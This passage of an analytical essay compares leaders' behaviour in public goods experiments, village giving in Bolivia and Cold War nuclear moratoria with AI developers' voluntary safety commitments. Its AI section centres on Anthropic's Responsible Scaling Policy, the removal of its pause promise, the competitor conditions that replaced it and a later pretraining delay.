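Over the first 16 rounds, players gave an average of 15.70 tokens in groups with volunteer leaders, 8.74 in groups with imposed leaders and 10.04 in leaderless groups. Imposing a leader did not raise contributions, and the small shortfall compared with leaderless groups could be due to chance.

Volunteers may have done better because generous people tend to go first, or because followers respond more warmly to someone who chose to lead. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the imposed role went to whoever sat in the matching seat. However, followers didn't match volunteers much more closely than they matched imposed leaders. They gave about 3.1 tokens less than a volunteer and 4.1 less than an imposed leader, and the difference between these gaps isn't significant.

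These groups rarely lacked a volunteer. Eleven of the 17 had a leader in all 16 rounds, five had no leader in one round, and one had none in three. Groups that always had a volunteer contributed the most. Rivas and Sutter treat the missing leaders as the cause of low contributions, but low contributions may also have discouraged people from leading.

A group could have a leader in every round even if each volunteer quit after a few turns, so testing whether people agree to lead again requires knowing who led each round. *Who are the voluntary leaders?* (Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger, 2012) lists this for ten groups of four in Montpellier, which played 20 rounds under the same 60-second rule. Somebody led in 191 of the 200 rounds. Most of the nine rounds without a leader came late, and three groups had no leader in the final round.

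In their list, 32 of the 36 people who led at least once before the final round led again. The same person led twice in a row in 50 of 184 cases (27 per cent), about as often as if each group had chosen its leader at random. After allowing for differences between people, Préget and colleagues estimate that having just led made someone about 7.5 percentage points less likely to lead in the next round. Since most leaders led again later, this looks more like taking turns than giving up.

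But the list only records who moved first. Leaders moved in less than ten seconds on average, so a slower player who also wanted to lead would look like someone who had declined.

Players also had a financial reason to lead again. They had 20 tokens each, and m was 0.5. Leaders gave 12.8 tokens on average and followers 7.2, while in rounds without a leader everyone gave about 1.4. At those averages, a leader earned 24.4 tokens, a follower 30.0 and a player in a round without a leader 21.4. Each player earned the most when somebody else led, but leading still earned more than having no leader. This comparison probably overstates the gain from leading, because most rounds without a leader came near the end, when contributions were low anyway.

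Préget and colleagues had first classified the participants with the strategy method. Conditional cooperators led in 32 per cent of rounds and free riders in 16 per cent, and no free rider led in the first round. The most generous leaders had schedules that fitted none of the standard types. Some of them gave the same amount whatever others gave, so they may be hard to discourage.

Leaders who returned to the role still cut back. Préget and colleagues estimate that leaders' contributions fell by about 0.44 tokens a round, and that followers' contributions fell by about 0.39 tokens a round in addition to their response to the leader's decline. In the version published in 2016, Willinger and co-authors likewise report that volunteers didn't prevent the usual decay in contributions.

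Groups can also find volunteers regularly even when most of their members are reluctant to lead. Préget and colleagues cite an experiment by Haigner and Wakolbinger (2010) that offered the role of leader to one randomly chosen member of each group. Only five of the 18 people accepted. If each member of a group of four accepted independently at that rate, the group would have at least one volunteer about 73 per cent of the time.

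### When the experimenter asks before every round

Before each of ten rounds, Yu and Kocher asked all four group members whether they wanted to lead, and drew lots if several did. This measures willingness to lead better than a race to move first does. Two members of each group had an m of 0.4 and the other two had an m of 0.8, so leading paid off for some and not for others.

| | Members with m = 0.4 | Members with m = 0.8 |
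| --- | --- | --- |
| Share willing to lead, all rounds | 23% | 39% |
| Average earnings when leading | 23.4 | 34.8 |
| Average earnings when nobody led | 24.5 | 28.4 |
| Average earnings when following | 29.6 | 40.4 |

Members with the lower return gained nothing by leading. A third of them volunteered in the first round, and the share fell steadily after that. Members with the higher return did gain, and about 40 per cent of them volunteered throughout. By the end, about half of the groups had no leader.

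Yu and Kocher also found that the less followers had responded to a leader, the less likely that leader was to volunteer again in the next round. This is more direct evidence of withdrawal than the fixed-leader experiments provide. Resentment may not be the reason, since leaders could also learn from a weak response that leading won't pay. Willingness to lead fell only among the members for whom leading didn't pay, which suggests a financial motive. But leaders with the higher return also had less to resent, because they didn't earn significantly less than the followers with the lower return.

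Volunteer leaders gave more than assigned leaders, particularly those with the lower return, but followers hardly gave more in response. Followers with the lower return gave 25 per cent less than an assigned leader of their own type and 52 per cent less than a volunteer. In Jena, the gap was no wider for volunteers than for assigned leaders. Unequal returns may explain the difference, because they let followers choose whichever idea of fairness costs them less, equal contributions or equal earnings.

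Over the ten rounds, assigned leaders with the lower return cut their contributions, whereas volunteers with the same return did not. But fewer and fewer of these volunteers were willing to lead. The discouraged ones had probably stopped volunteering, which left the more committed ones in the role. Tracking only leaders' contributions would therefore miss this withdrawal.

The refusals lowered contributions. Players gave an average of 9.7 tokens out of 20 when a volunteer led and 4.6 when nobody did. Players in groups that never had the option of a leader gave 7.2. Over all rounds, players in groups with that option averaged 8.4, not significantly more than those in groups without it.

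### Votes on keeping a leader

In Jena, groups voted before rounds 17 and 21 on whether to have a leader for the next four rounds, and all four members had to agree. Groups with volunteer leaders voted on whether to keep allowing volunteers, while groups with a fixed leader voted on whether to keep that person. Some of the fixed leaders could reward or exclude a follower, and in one version the leader contributed last.

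| Kind of leader | Groups | In favour before round 17 | In favour before round 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Fixed, can reward | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| Fixed, can exclude | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Fixed, contributes last | 18 | 2 | 3 |

The unanimity rule makes leadership look less popular than it was. If each member independently voted yes with a probability of 80 per cent, only 41 per cent of groups would agree, the same share that kept volunteer leadership in the first vote. One follower could block a leader whom everyone else wanted, so a failed vote doesn't necessarily mean the leader resigned.

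The fixed leaders' votes are more informative, because a leader who voted no was refusing to go on. For leaders who could reward or exclude, Rivas and Sutter estimate that having led made a person 8 percentage points less likely to vote yes. The standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could be zero or a drop of more than 20 points. The power to reward or exclude may also have made the role more attractive than it is for an ordinary leader. Rivas and Sutter report 164 observations for this estimate, although 33 groups of four voting twice would have cast 264 votes.

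A person's vote depended more clearly on how much the other members had given than on whether that person had led. For each extra token the others had given on average over the first 16 rounds, a person was 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote for a leader. Groups that rejected leadership twice contributed the least both before and after the vote.

Support rose by about 13 percentage points between the two votes. Rivas and Sutter suggest that it rose because people had seen how badly their groups did without a leader in rounds 17 to 20.

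Levati and co-authors concluded from the earlier experiment that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader. That experiment included the 14 groups whose leader could exclude a follower. More than half of these 14 groups installed a leader in each vote, but only six did so both times. The conclusion must therefore either count only groups that agreed in both votes or include groups with other kinds of leader, which would have had to refuse more often.

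### Taking turns

If going first wears people down, groups could share the burden. In *Vanishing leadership and declining reciprocity in a sequential contribution experiment* (Figuieres, Masclet and Willinger, 2012), all group members contributed one after another, in a new random order each round. Groups of four or eight played 15 rounds, with 10 tokens each and m at 0.5. Some players saw what earlier movers had given, while others knew only their place in the order. An earlier version of the paper, *The economics of the telethon* (Masclet, Willinger and Figuieres, 2007), describes the same experiment.

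| Average contribution | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First mover, contributions visible | 6.36 | 6.31 |
| Last mover, contributions visible | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| First mover, contributions hidden | 3.94 | 3.07 |
| Last mover, contributions hidden | 4.15 | 3.43 |

When contributions were visible, people gave less the later they moved. The order made no significant difference when contributions were hidden, so first movers seem to have given more because others were watching.

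This decline happened within a single round, so it doesn't mean that anyone grew tired of leading. The same person might go first in round six and give 6 tokens, then go last in round seven and give 3. In groups of four, a player gave about 0.27 tokens more for each extra token in the average of earlier contributions, and this response didn't change significantly with the player's place in the order. Masclet and colleagues conclude that later movers gave less because they had fewer people left to influence. The title of the 2012 article mentions declining reciprocity, but in the 2007 version only the leadership effect declined.

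The average contribution fell over the 15 rounds in groups of four. It hardly changed in groups of eight that could see earlier contributions, even though contributions in those groups dropped by almost half between the first mover and the last in each round.

Rotation may have helped. The first mover in a group of eight earned about 3 tokens less than the last mover, but each member went first only about twice in 15 rounds, and the random order evened out the losses. But the evidence is thin. Only six groups of eight could see earlier contributions, and their average contribution of 5.03 tokens wasn't significantly above the 4.20 in groups of eight that contributed simultaneously. Masclet and colleagues also don't report first movers' contributions round by round, so it remains possible that first movers became less generous while others made up the difference.

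### A first follower

One person can also share the burden by joining the leader before the rest decide. Cartwright and colleagues tested this in their groups of five over 20 rounds, with a computer redrawing the order each round. In the new version, the leader contributed first, a second player (the first follower) responded, and the other three then chose at the same time.

| | Groups | Total given, out of 25 | Leader gives, out of 5 | Leader earns | Later followers earn |
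| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leader | 5 | 8.65 | 2.71 | 5.75 | 6.98 |
| Two leaders at once | 9 | 11.13 | 2.89 | 6.57 | 7.66 |
| Leader, then first follower | 8 | 13.14 | 3.66 | 6.60 | 8.15 |
| All five in turn | 4 | 8.14 | 2.40 | 5.86 | 6.95 |

Both leaders and groups gave the most when there was a first follower. The first follower gave on average 83 per cent as much as the leader, whereas followers in general gave about 60 per cent of the contributions they had seen. First followers had some influence over the remaining three members, which gave them a reason to be generous.

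A leader who cared only about money had less reason to give in this version, because a first follower who gave little could undermine the leader's example. In the strategic-leader model, such a leader must expect at least 47 per cent of the others to be conditional cooperators for giving to pay, compared with 37.5 per cent when leading alone. Leaders still gave more, which fits Cartwright and colleagues' idea that people dislike sacrificing alone. A wish for equal earnings can't explain this, since later followers earned 1.55 tokens more than the leader, compared with 1.23 more in groups with one leader.

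The experiment supports this explanation only weakly, though it is plausible. Leaders with a first follower didn't give significantly more than single leaders, and the difference in group totals was marginally significant (p = 0.06). Contributions fell over the 20 rounds in groups with a first follower, while they stayed low but steady in groups with a single leader. A first follower may therefore encourage people to lead generously but fail to stop contributions from falling.

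### Starting again with the same leader

Groups that can't change their leader can still mark a new beginning. In *Not Just Like Starting Over*, an experiment in Barcelona, 52 groups of four each had the same leader for 36 rounds, divided into three parts of 12. Players had 40 tokens a round, and m was 0.5. They knew from the start that there would be three parts.

Before the second and third parts, 15 groups started again without advice or a message. Another 13 read advice from the experimenters, which explained why contributions usually fall and recommended that followers give at least as much as the leader. In 12 groups the leader wrote a message to the followers, and the last 12 had both.

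| Average contribution | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart only: leaders | 21.9 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Restart only: followers | 18.4 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Advice: leaders | 21.9 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Advice: followers | 16.5 | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| Message: leaders | 23.3 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Message: followers | 18.4 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| Advice and message: leaders | 25.7 | 30.7 | 28.2 |
| Advice and message: followers | 20.7 | 26.4 | 25.4 |

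Leaders' contributions recovered at the first restart in all four versions. Between rounds 12 and 13, they rose by 8.7 tokens with a restart alone and by 19.2 tokens with advice. But contributions fell again over the next 12 rounds in every version. In the groups with advice, leaders' average for the second part was only one token higher than for the first. A second restart without advice or a message didn't raise leaders' contributions significantly.

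Leaders faced the same three people in round 13 as in round 12, so even a brief recovery suggests that they hadn't given up on their followers for good. They may have cut back partly because the first part was ending, or they may have been willing to risk another attempt once 12 new rounds lay ahead.

In groups that only restarted, leaders gave as much in the third part of the 36 rounds as in the first, but followers gave 4.5 tokens less, and the gap between them grew from 3.5 tokens to 8.4. Leaders still had a financial reason to carry on. On these averages, they earned about 50 tokens a round in the third part, compared with the 40 everyone would have earned if nobody had given.

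The leader's message had a more lasting effect. Leaders could write whatever they liked, and 10 of the 12 who sent a message without the experimenters' advice included a suggestion the first time. Contributions still fell during the second part, but from a higher level. After the second message, contributions held steady until the last two rounds. The gap between leaders and followers shrank from 4.9 tokens in the first part to 1.7 in the third, when leaders earned about 68 tokens a round. Adding the advice to the message brought no further improvement.

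## Evidence from villages and from arms control

Leaders in laboratory experiments are mostly students who risk a few euros among strangers. A village president risks a reputation among neighbours, and a state, like an AI developer, risks falling behind a rival. A field experiment with village leaders can identify a cause because researchers randomly choose which groups have a leader. For states, the only evidence is historical, which can show the order of events and the reasons people gave, but not what a government would have done if its rival had acted differently.

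### Village presidents in Bolivia

For *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Jack and Recalde (2015) worked in 52 rural communities, each with an elected, unpaid president. They held 104 sessions of four to six people, with 580 participants in all. Everyone earned 35 bolivianos, about three quarters of a day's farm wage, for answering a questionnaire, and could then give some of it towards environmental education books for the local school. Each book cost 10 bolivianos.

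In some sessions everyone gave in private. In others, the president or a randomly chosen resident first announced a contribution aloud, and the rest then gave in private.

| Who gave first | Sessions | Leader gave | Each of the others gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34 | – | 7.8 |
| Random resident | 36 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| President | 34 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

Sessions led by a president raised about 20 per cent more in total than sessions without a leader, although the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Having a randomly chosen resident lead made no difference to the total.

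Followers gave 55 per cent as much as the president, a wider gap than in the pooled laboratory experiments, where they gave about 80 per cent as much as the leader. Nearly all of the extra money came from the presidents. On the raw averages, a president gave 6.5 bolivianos more than someone giving in private, while the four or five followers together added about 0.3.

Followers still paid attention to the president. Compared with people in sessions without a leader, they were 15 percentage points more likely to give at least 10 bolivianos if the president did, and 18 points less likely if the president gave less. So a low contribution from the president could do harm, and a high one seems to have moved some people from one five-boliviano coin to two. But Jack and Recalde found no sign that followers' average contribution rose steadily with the president's. They estimate a matching slope of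 about zero, with a margin of error that excludes anything near the laboratory's 0.7. The experiment randomized who led but not how much they gave, so it provides stronger evidence about the effect of having a president lead than about the effect of a president giving more.

Presidents may also have given more because the whole room was listening, while a cardboard partition hid what followers gave. Only eight presidents gave in private, too few to show how much the audience mattered.

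Followers also had a reason to respond that laboratory players lack. They didn't know exactly what the books were worth, so a large gift from the president could suggest that the books were good. Jack and Recalde let every leader and about half of the other participants inspect the books beforehand. Followers who hadn't seen the books responded more strongly to the president's gift, but those who had seen them responded too. Randomly chosen residents who resembled a typical president in education, wealth and similar traits had about as much influence as a real president.

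Everyone gave only once, so a president who felt let down had no later contribution to cut.

### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

On 29 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He hoped to set a good example, according to the text that the diplomat V. Safronchuk (1985) sent to the United Nations the next day. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States joined. That spring, Moscow had told an American research centre that it was ready to stop on 6 August but might cancel if the United States didn't follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

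President Ronald Reagan refused to join. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that he argued the United States lagged in perfecting advanced weapons, and that he instead invited a Soviet team to watch a test in Nevada.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium anyway, in January 1986, to 31 March. On 29 March he promised to continue it for as long as the United States carried out no more tests. The United States kept testing, and in April Moscow announced that the moratorium was ending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. But the Soviet Union did not resume testing, and on 14 May Gorbachev extended the halt again in a televised speech about the Chernobyl accident. On 18 August he extended it to 1 January 1987. In that speech, which is in the Reagan Library's folder *USSR – Gorbachev Speeches*, he complained that the United States had set off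 18 nuclear devices in a year, three of them unannounced.

In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American explosion of 1987, and it did so in February, after more than 18 months without a test. A state either tests or doesn't, so a moratorium can't decline gradually as laboratory contributions do. But each deadline gave Gorbachev a chance to reconsider, much as a new round does for a leader in the laboratory.

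### Why Moscow resumed

Seven senior officials explained their reasons in a secret paper for the Communist Party's Central Committee on 8 December, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Zaykov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1986). They counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They also expected "certain political costs", which they didn't specify. *Soviet N-tests to resume* (NZPA-Reuter, 1986) reported that the government also cited national security in public and blamed Reagan's refusal to stop testing. The officials had no foreign audience to impress in a secret paper, so its agreement with the public statement makes it more likely that the stated reason was real.

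The Soviet plan also looks like the withdrawal of a leader whom others have not matched. The Soviet Union would wait for the first American test, then test about as often as it had before the moratorium, and stop again whenever the United States agreed to stop. In public goods game terms, it would no longer lead but was still willing to follow.

The officials feared losing ground to a rival, which is a different motive from resenting an unfair share of the burden. General Nikolay Chervov, an arms control spokesman for the Soviet General Staff, had made the same point in June, saying that the side that keeps testing gains information while the other "falls significantly behind". In the theory of leadership, this is the leader's loss when a follower falls short, and here it could grow with every American test.

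Propaganda is another possible motive. American government analysts, whose reports are in the same Reagan Library folder, thought Gorbachev had aimed the August extension mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. A leader can gain sympathy from such an audience even if the rival doesn't follow, because the refusal makes the leader look better. If this was the main purpose, Moscow may have resumed testing because it expected to gain little more sympathy, regardless of how the American tests affected Soviet security.

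The Soviet papers partly support this reading. Zaykov and colleagues wanted to limit the number of tests in 1987 to keep the foreign policy benefit of the moratorium, and they timed the announcement to suit Western weekend news coverage. A draft resolution accompanying their proposal, *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), called for press conferences in Washington and New York. But governments also publicise policies they believe in, and the historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev found nuclear weapons morally repugnant.

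Military timing may have mattered too. Reagan said that the United States needed to run tests the Soviets had already done, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past (1985). If he was right, Moscow gave up little by stopping at first, and it may have started again once its designers had something new to test. The draft resolution gave the defence ministry and the commission for military industry one week to propose tests for 1987. The short deadline could mean that plans were well advanced, or that the leadership had decided to resume before it knew what it wanted to test. Chervov's remarks suggest that by mid-1986 at least some officers thought the halt had significant drawbacks.

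The two governments also disagreed about verification. In December 1985, the White House insisted that any limit on testing required better ways to check compliance (Reagan Library, 1985). In July 1986, American seismologists began setting up three monitoring stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes the project, which Cochran had proposed.

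The stations didn't change the administration's position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), a State Department spokesman said in August that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". Better verification would not have met that objection. In a public goods game, everyone gains from the pot, but Reagan's government didn't believe the United States would gain from an end to testing. Dwight Eisenhower had judged differently in 1958, when, according to von Hippel and colleagues, he joined a unilateral Soviet moratorium after five months.

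Gorbachev's example may have had more influence on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit Soviet openness about the test site, though they were campaigning for a test ban and have an interest in that explanation. It took another six years to get enough votes in the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

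### The reductions of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw large numbers of nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and he challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later, Gorbachev told him that it would, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat extended the Soviet pledges for Russia in January 1992. The research organisation NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, as Susan Koch notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

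Two cases with opposite outcomes can't show how often states match one another, or which of the many differences between the cases mattered most. They can still count against some simple explanations, such as the idea that states follow only when they can check what the leader is doing. The 1991 pledges had no legal force, and NTI describes them as non-verifiable, yet Gorbachev matched them at once. The United States declined to join the moratorium even though seismographs could detect many nuclear tests.

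Bush, the first mover in 1991, also knew more than a laboratory leader does about how the other side would respond. He wrote to Gorbachev in advance and telephoned him on the morning of the speech. In the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev asks whether Bush is acting unilaterally and then gives a positive answer "in principle". They agreed that Bush could say publicly that he expected a favourable response. A laboratory leader has to contribute without that assurance. Gorbachev had also sounded out American opinion in 1985, but he went ahead without a promise from Reagan.

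Gorbachev also had good reasons to say yes. Bush's initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. So although Bush moved first in September, he could also be described as a late follower. Gorbachev also needed Western goodwill. In the same call, he mentioned that he had just sent the British prime minister detailed figures on Soviet debt for the group of leading industrial countries.

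Leading was probably a smaller sacrifice for the United States in 1991 than it had been for the Soviet Union in 1985. Bush gave up tactical weapons on navy ships but left the missile submarines alone. In the National Security Archive's view, the tactical weapons had never served American security, since the United States had far more coastline to protect. Gorbachev had stopped all Soviet nuclear testing while the United States continued its own. The rivalry had also eased by 1991, so falling behind was less dangerous for either side. Bush had a reason to hurry, too, because he doubted that Gorbachev would stay in power much longer.

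Even then, the United States would not give up testing. When Gorbachev asked during the call whether the initiative covered it, Bush replied, "We're reluctant on testing." The two governments were about to withdraw thousands of weapons without inspections, so distrust of Moscow can hardly have been the main obstacle by then. The American government still wanted to test, as it had when Reagan turned down the moratorium six years earlier.

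## What AI developers promised, matched and withdrew

The Soviet Union began its moratorium by stopping tests it was already carrying out, whereas Anthropic began with a promise about models it hadn't yet built. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI systems helping people make biological weapons. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. The policy also included a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing such models until the required safeguards are ready.

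### A promise that never came due

In its summary of an October 2024 policy revision, Anthropic described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It ended that commitment on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version lists the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A shorter list covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

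Anthropic almost certainly never had to pause under the old policy. When it announced version 3.0, the company reviewed what the policy had achieved in two and a half years and mentioned no pause (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.0 itself, it says that a situation in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen".

To comply with the old policy, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards for some models. It also applied them when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. But it withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had delayed any training.

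Anthropic had already loosened parts of its promise, though the safeguards it used became stronger over the same period. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what those safeguards had to prevent. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and it also added new thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research.

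### What rivals had matched

Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its policy. Within a few months, OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, both broadly similar to Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. The three companies set different conditions for stopping, and each included an exception in case rivals were less careful.

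| Developer | When it would stop | What it could do if rivals were less careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Safeguards fall short of what a model's capabilities require | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Lower its safeguards, if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
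| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | A model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready, although other measures may be enough (2024 version) | Decline to adopt some protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones (2025 version) |

OpenAI set a higher bar for halting development than Anthropic did. OpenAI's policy required safeguards before releasing a model at the level below Critical, but allowed development to continue. Google DeepMind allowed itself more discretion. This looks like the behavior of followers in laboratory experiments, who only partly match what leaders give. But written policies have no common unit for calculating a matching ratio, and a company with a weaker policy may still be more careful in practice.

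The first row also complicates Anthropic's account of its earlier policy. In version 3.0, the company says that this policy applied whether or not other developers did the same. But since 2024 a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The February change replaced a requirement to stop unless an exception applied with a requirement to stop only in specified situations.

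### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

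Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. This differs from the complaint behind the leader's curse, because in a public goods game the leader's contribution always helps the group, even if no one follows. If Anthropic is right, a lone pause would be like a token that makes the pot smaller, and a developer shouldn't pause alone, no matter how patient or generous it is.

One weakness of the argument is that any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. The argument also depends on those rivals continuing at about the same speed if the developer pauses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes other companies to race too. If he is right, they might slow down somewhat when Anthropic does, and a lone pause would do more good than Anthropic expects. Nobody has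 tested either view, because no leading developer has stopped long enough to show how the others would respond.

The announcement also gives reasons that would apply even if rivals had fully matched the policy. One is that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

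Another reason is that Anthropic might have been unable to meet its own standards for more capable models. The company cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised to pause until it met a standard nobody can meet would have to pause indefinitely.

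Anthropic also blames slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. It had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would be helping to impose safeguards on everyone. California, New York and the European Union adopted rules on publishing safety frameworks, but the company saw little progress at the US federal level.

Anthropic doesn't list commercial pressure among its reasons, but it acknowledges in version 3.0 that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A financial interest that large makes the commercial explanation plausible but doesn't show that commercial pressure was decisive.

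The new wording gives some hints about which reasons mattered. Anthropic replaced lists of required safeguards with a general requirement for a "strong argument" that risks are low, which suggests that the difficulty of judging thresholds and safeguards was one of them. If it had worried only about careless rivals, it could have kept the old policy and relied on the footnote's exception, or broadened it. The new commitments that depend on competitors fit the collective action argument. A company moved only by profit would have had little reason to promise any delay.

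Anthropic's reasoning was also mostly about the future. Leaders in laboratory experiments cut their contributions after seeing how little followers gave, but Anthropic changed its policy before it had paused and before any rival had taken advantage of a pause. Anthropic was more like a player who declines to lead because they expect followers to keep their money.

### What the competitor appendix requires

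Anthropic moved its remaining promises to delay into an appendix on competitors. The wording of those promises is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Both firm promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model meets this definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, plausibly because AI is automating the research. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed would bring two years' improvements, equivalent to using 81 times as much.

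Anthropic must then consider how close its competitors are and how well they manage their own risks.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
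| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | Nothing specific | No |

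The appendix doesn't list the last situation, which is what remains when the first two don't apply. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it dropped the old commitment. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added a statement to this effect in April, in version 3.1, and described that revision as mostly a clarification.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it goes ahead mainly because competitors would pose similar risks anyway. It must publish what it knows about those competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules don't require a delay, but they make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without anyone noticing.

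The table resembles the schedules that participants fill in under the strategy method. A typical conditional cooperator responds to the average contribution, so if one of three other players gives nothing, the average falls by a third and the conditional cooperator gives somewhat less. But Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors depends on the least careful one. If it had three close competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all three would meet it about 51 per cent of the time. Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence that they had.

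Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is less demanding than it looks. A developer with no close competitor gives up little by waiting, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A long delay could therefore let competitors catch up, which would release Anthropic from the promise.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. A promise to stop matters only if it holds when stopping would require a large sacrifice. Anthropic kept the promise while doing so required little, and removed it before its models reached the levels at which it might have had to pause. In the meantime, the company had benefited from its reputation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible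 practice. He doesn't say how many came because of the pause commitment, but employees who did had reason to feel misled.

Anthropic says it had always described the policy as a document that would change, and that it changed it openly. It says it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but argues that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It argues that it is more honest to publish what the industry needs to do and how far Anthropic's own practice falls short of that. The new version also requires more reporting and, in some cases, outside review.

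A company that reserves the right to revise its policy can rebut a charge of deception more easily than one of unreliability, because rivals have less reason to believe its next promise. Gächter and Renner found that followers give more after a generous example largely because they expect other followers to give more. A promise that the leader can revoke just before it requires a sacrifice is unlikely to raise those expectations much.

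The critics have a weaker case if they mean that Anthropic cancelled a pause that was due, because there is no evidence that it did. The old policy also made an exception for cases where rivals were careless, so the promise was never as unconditional as some of its admirers, and later Anthropic itself, made it sound.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic removed the commitment, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text and other data. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

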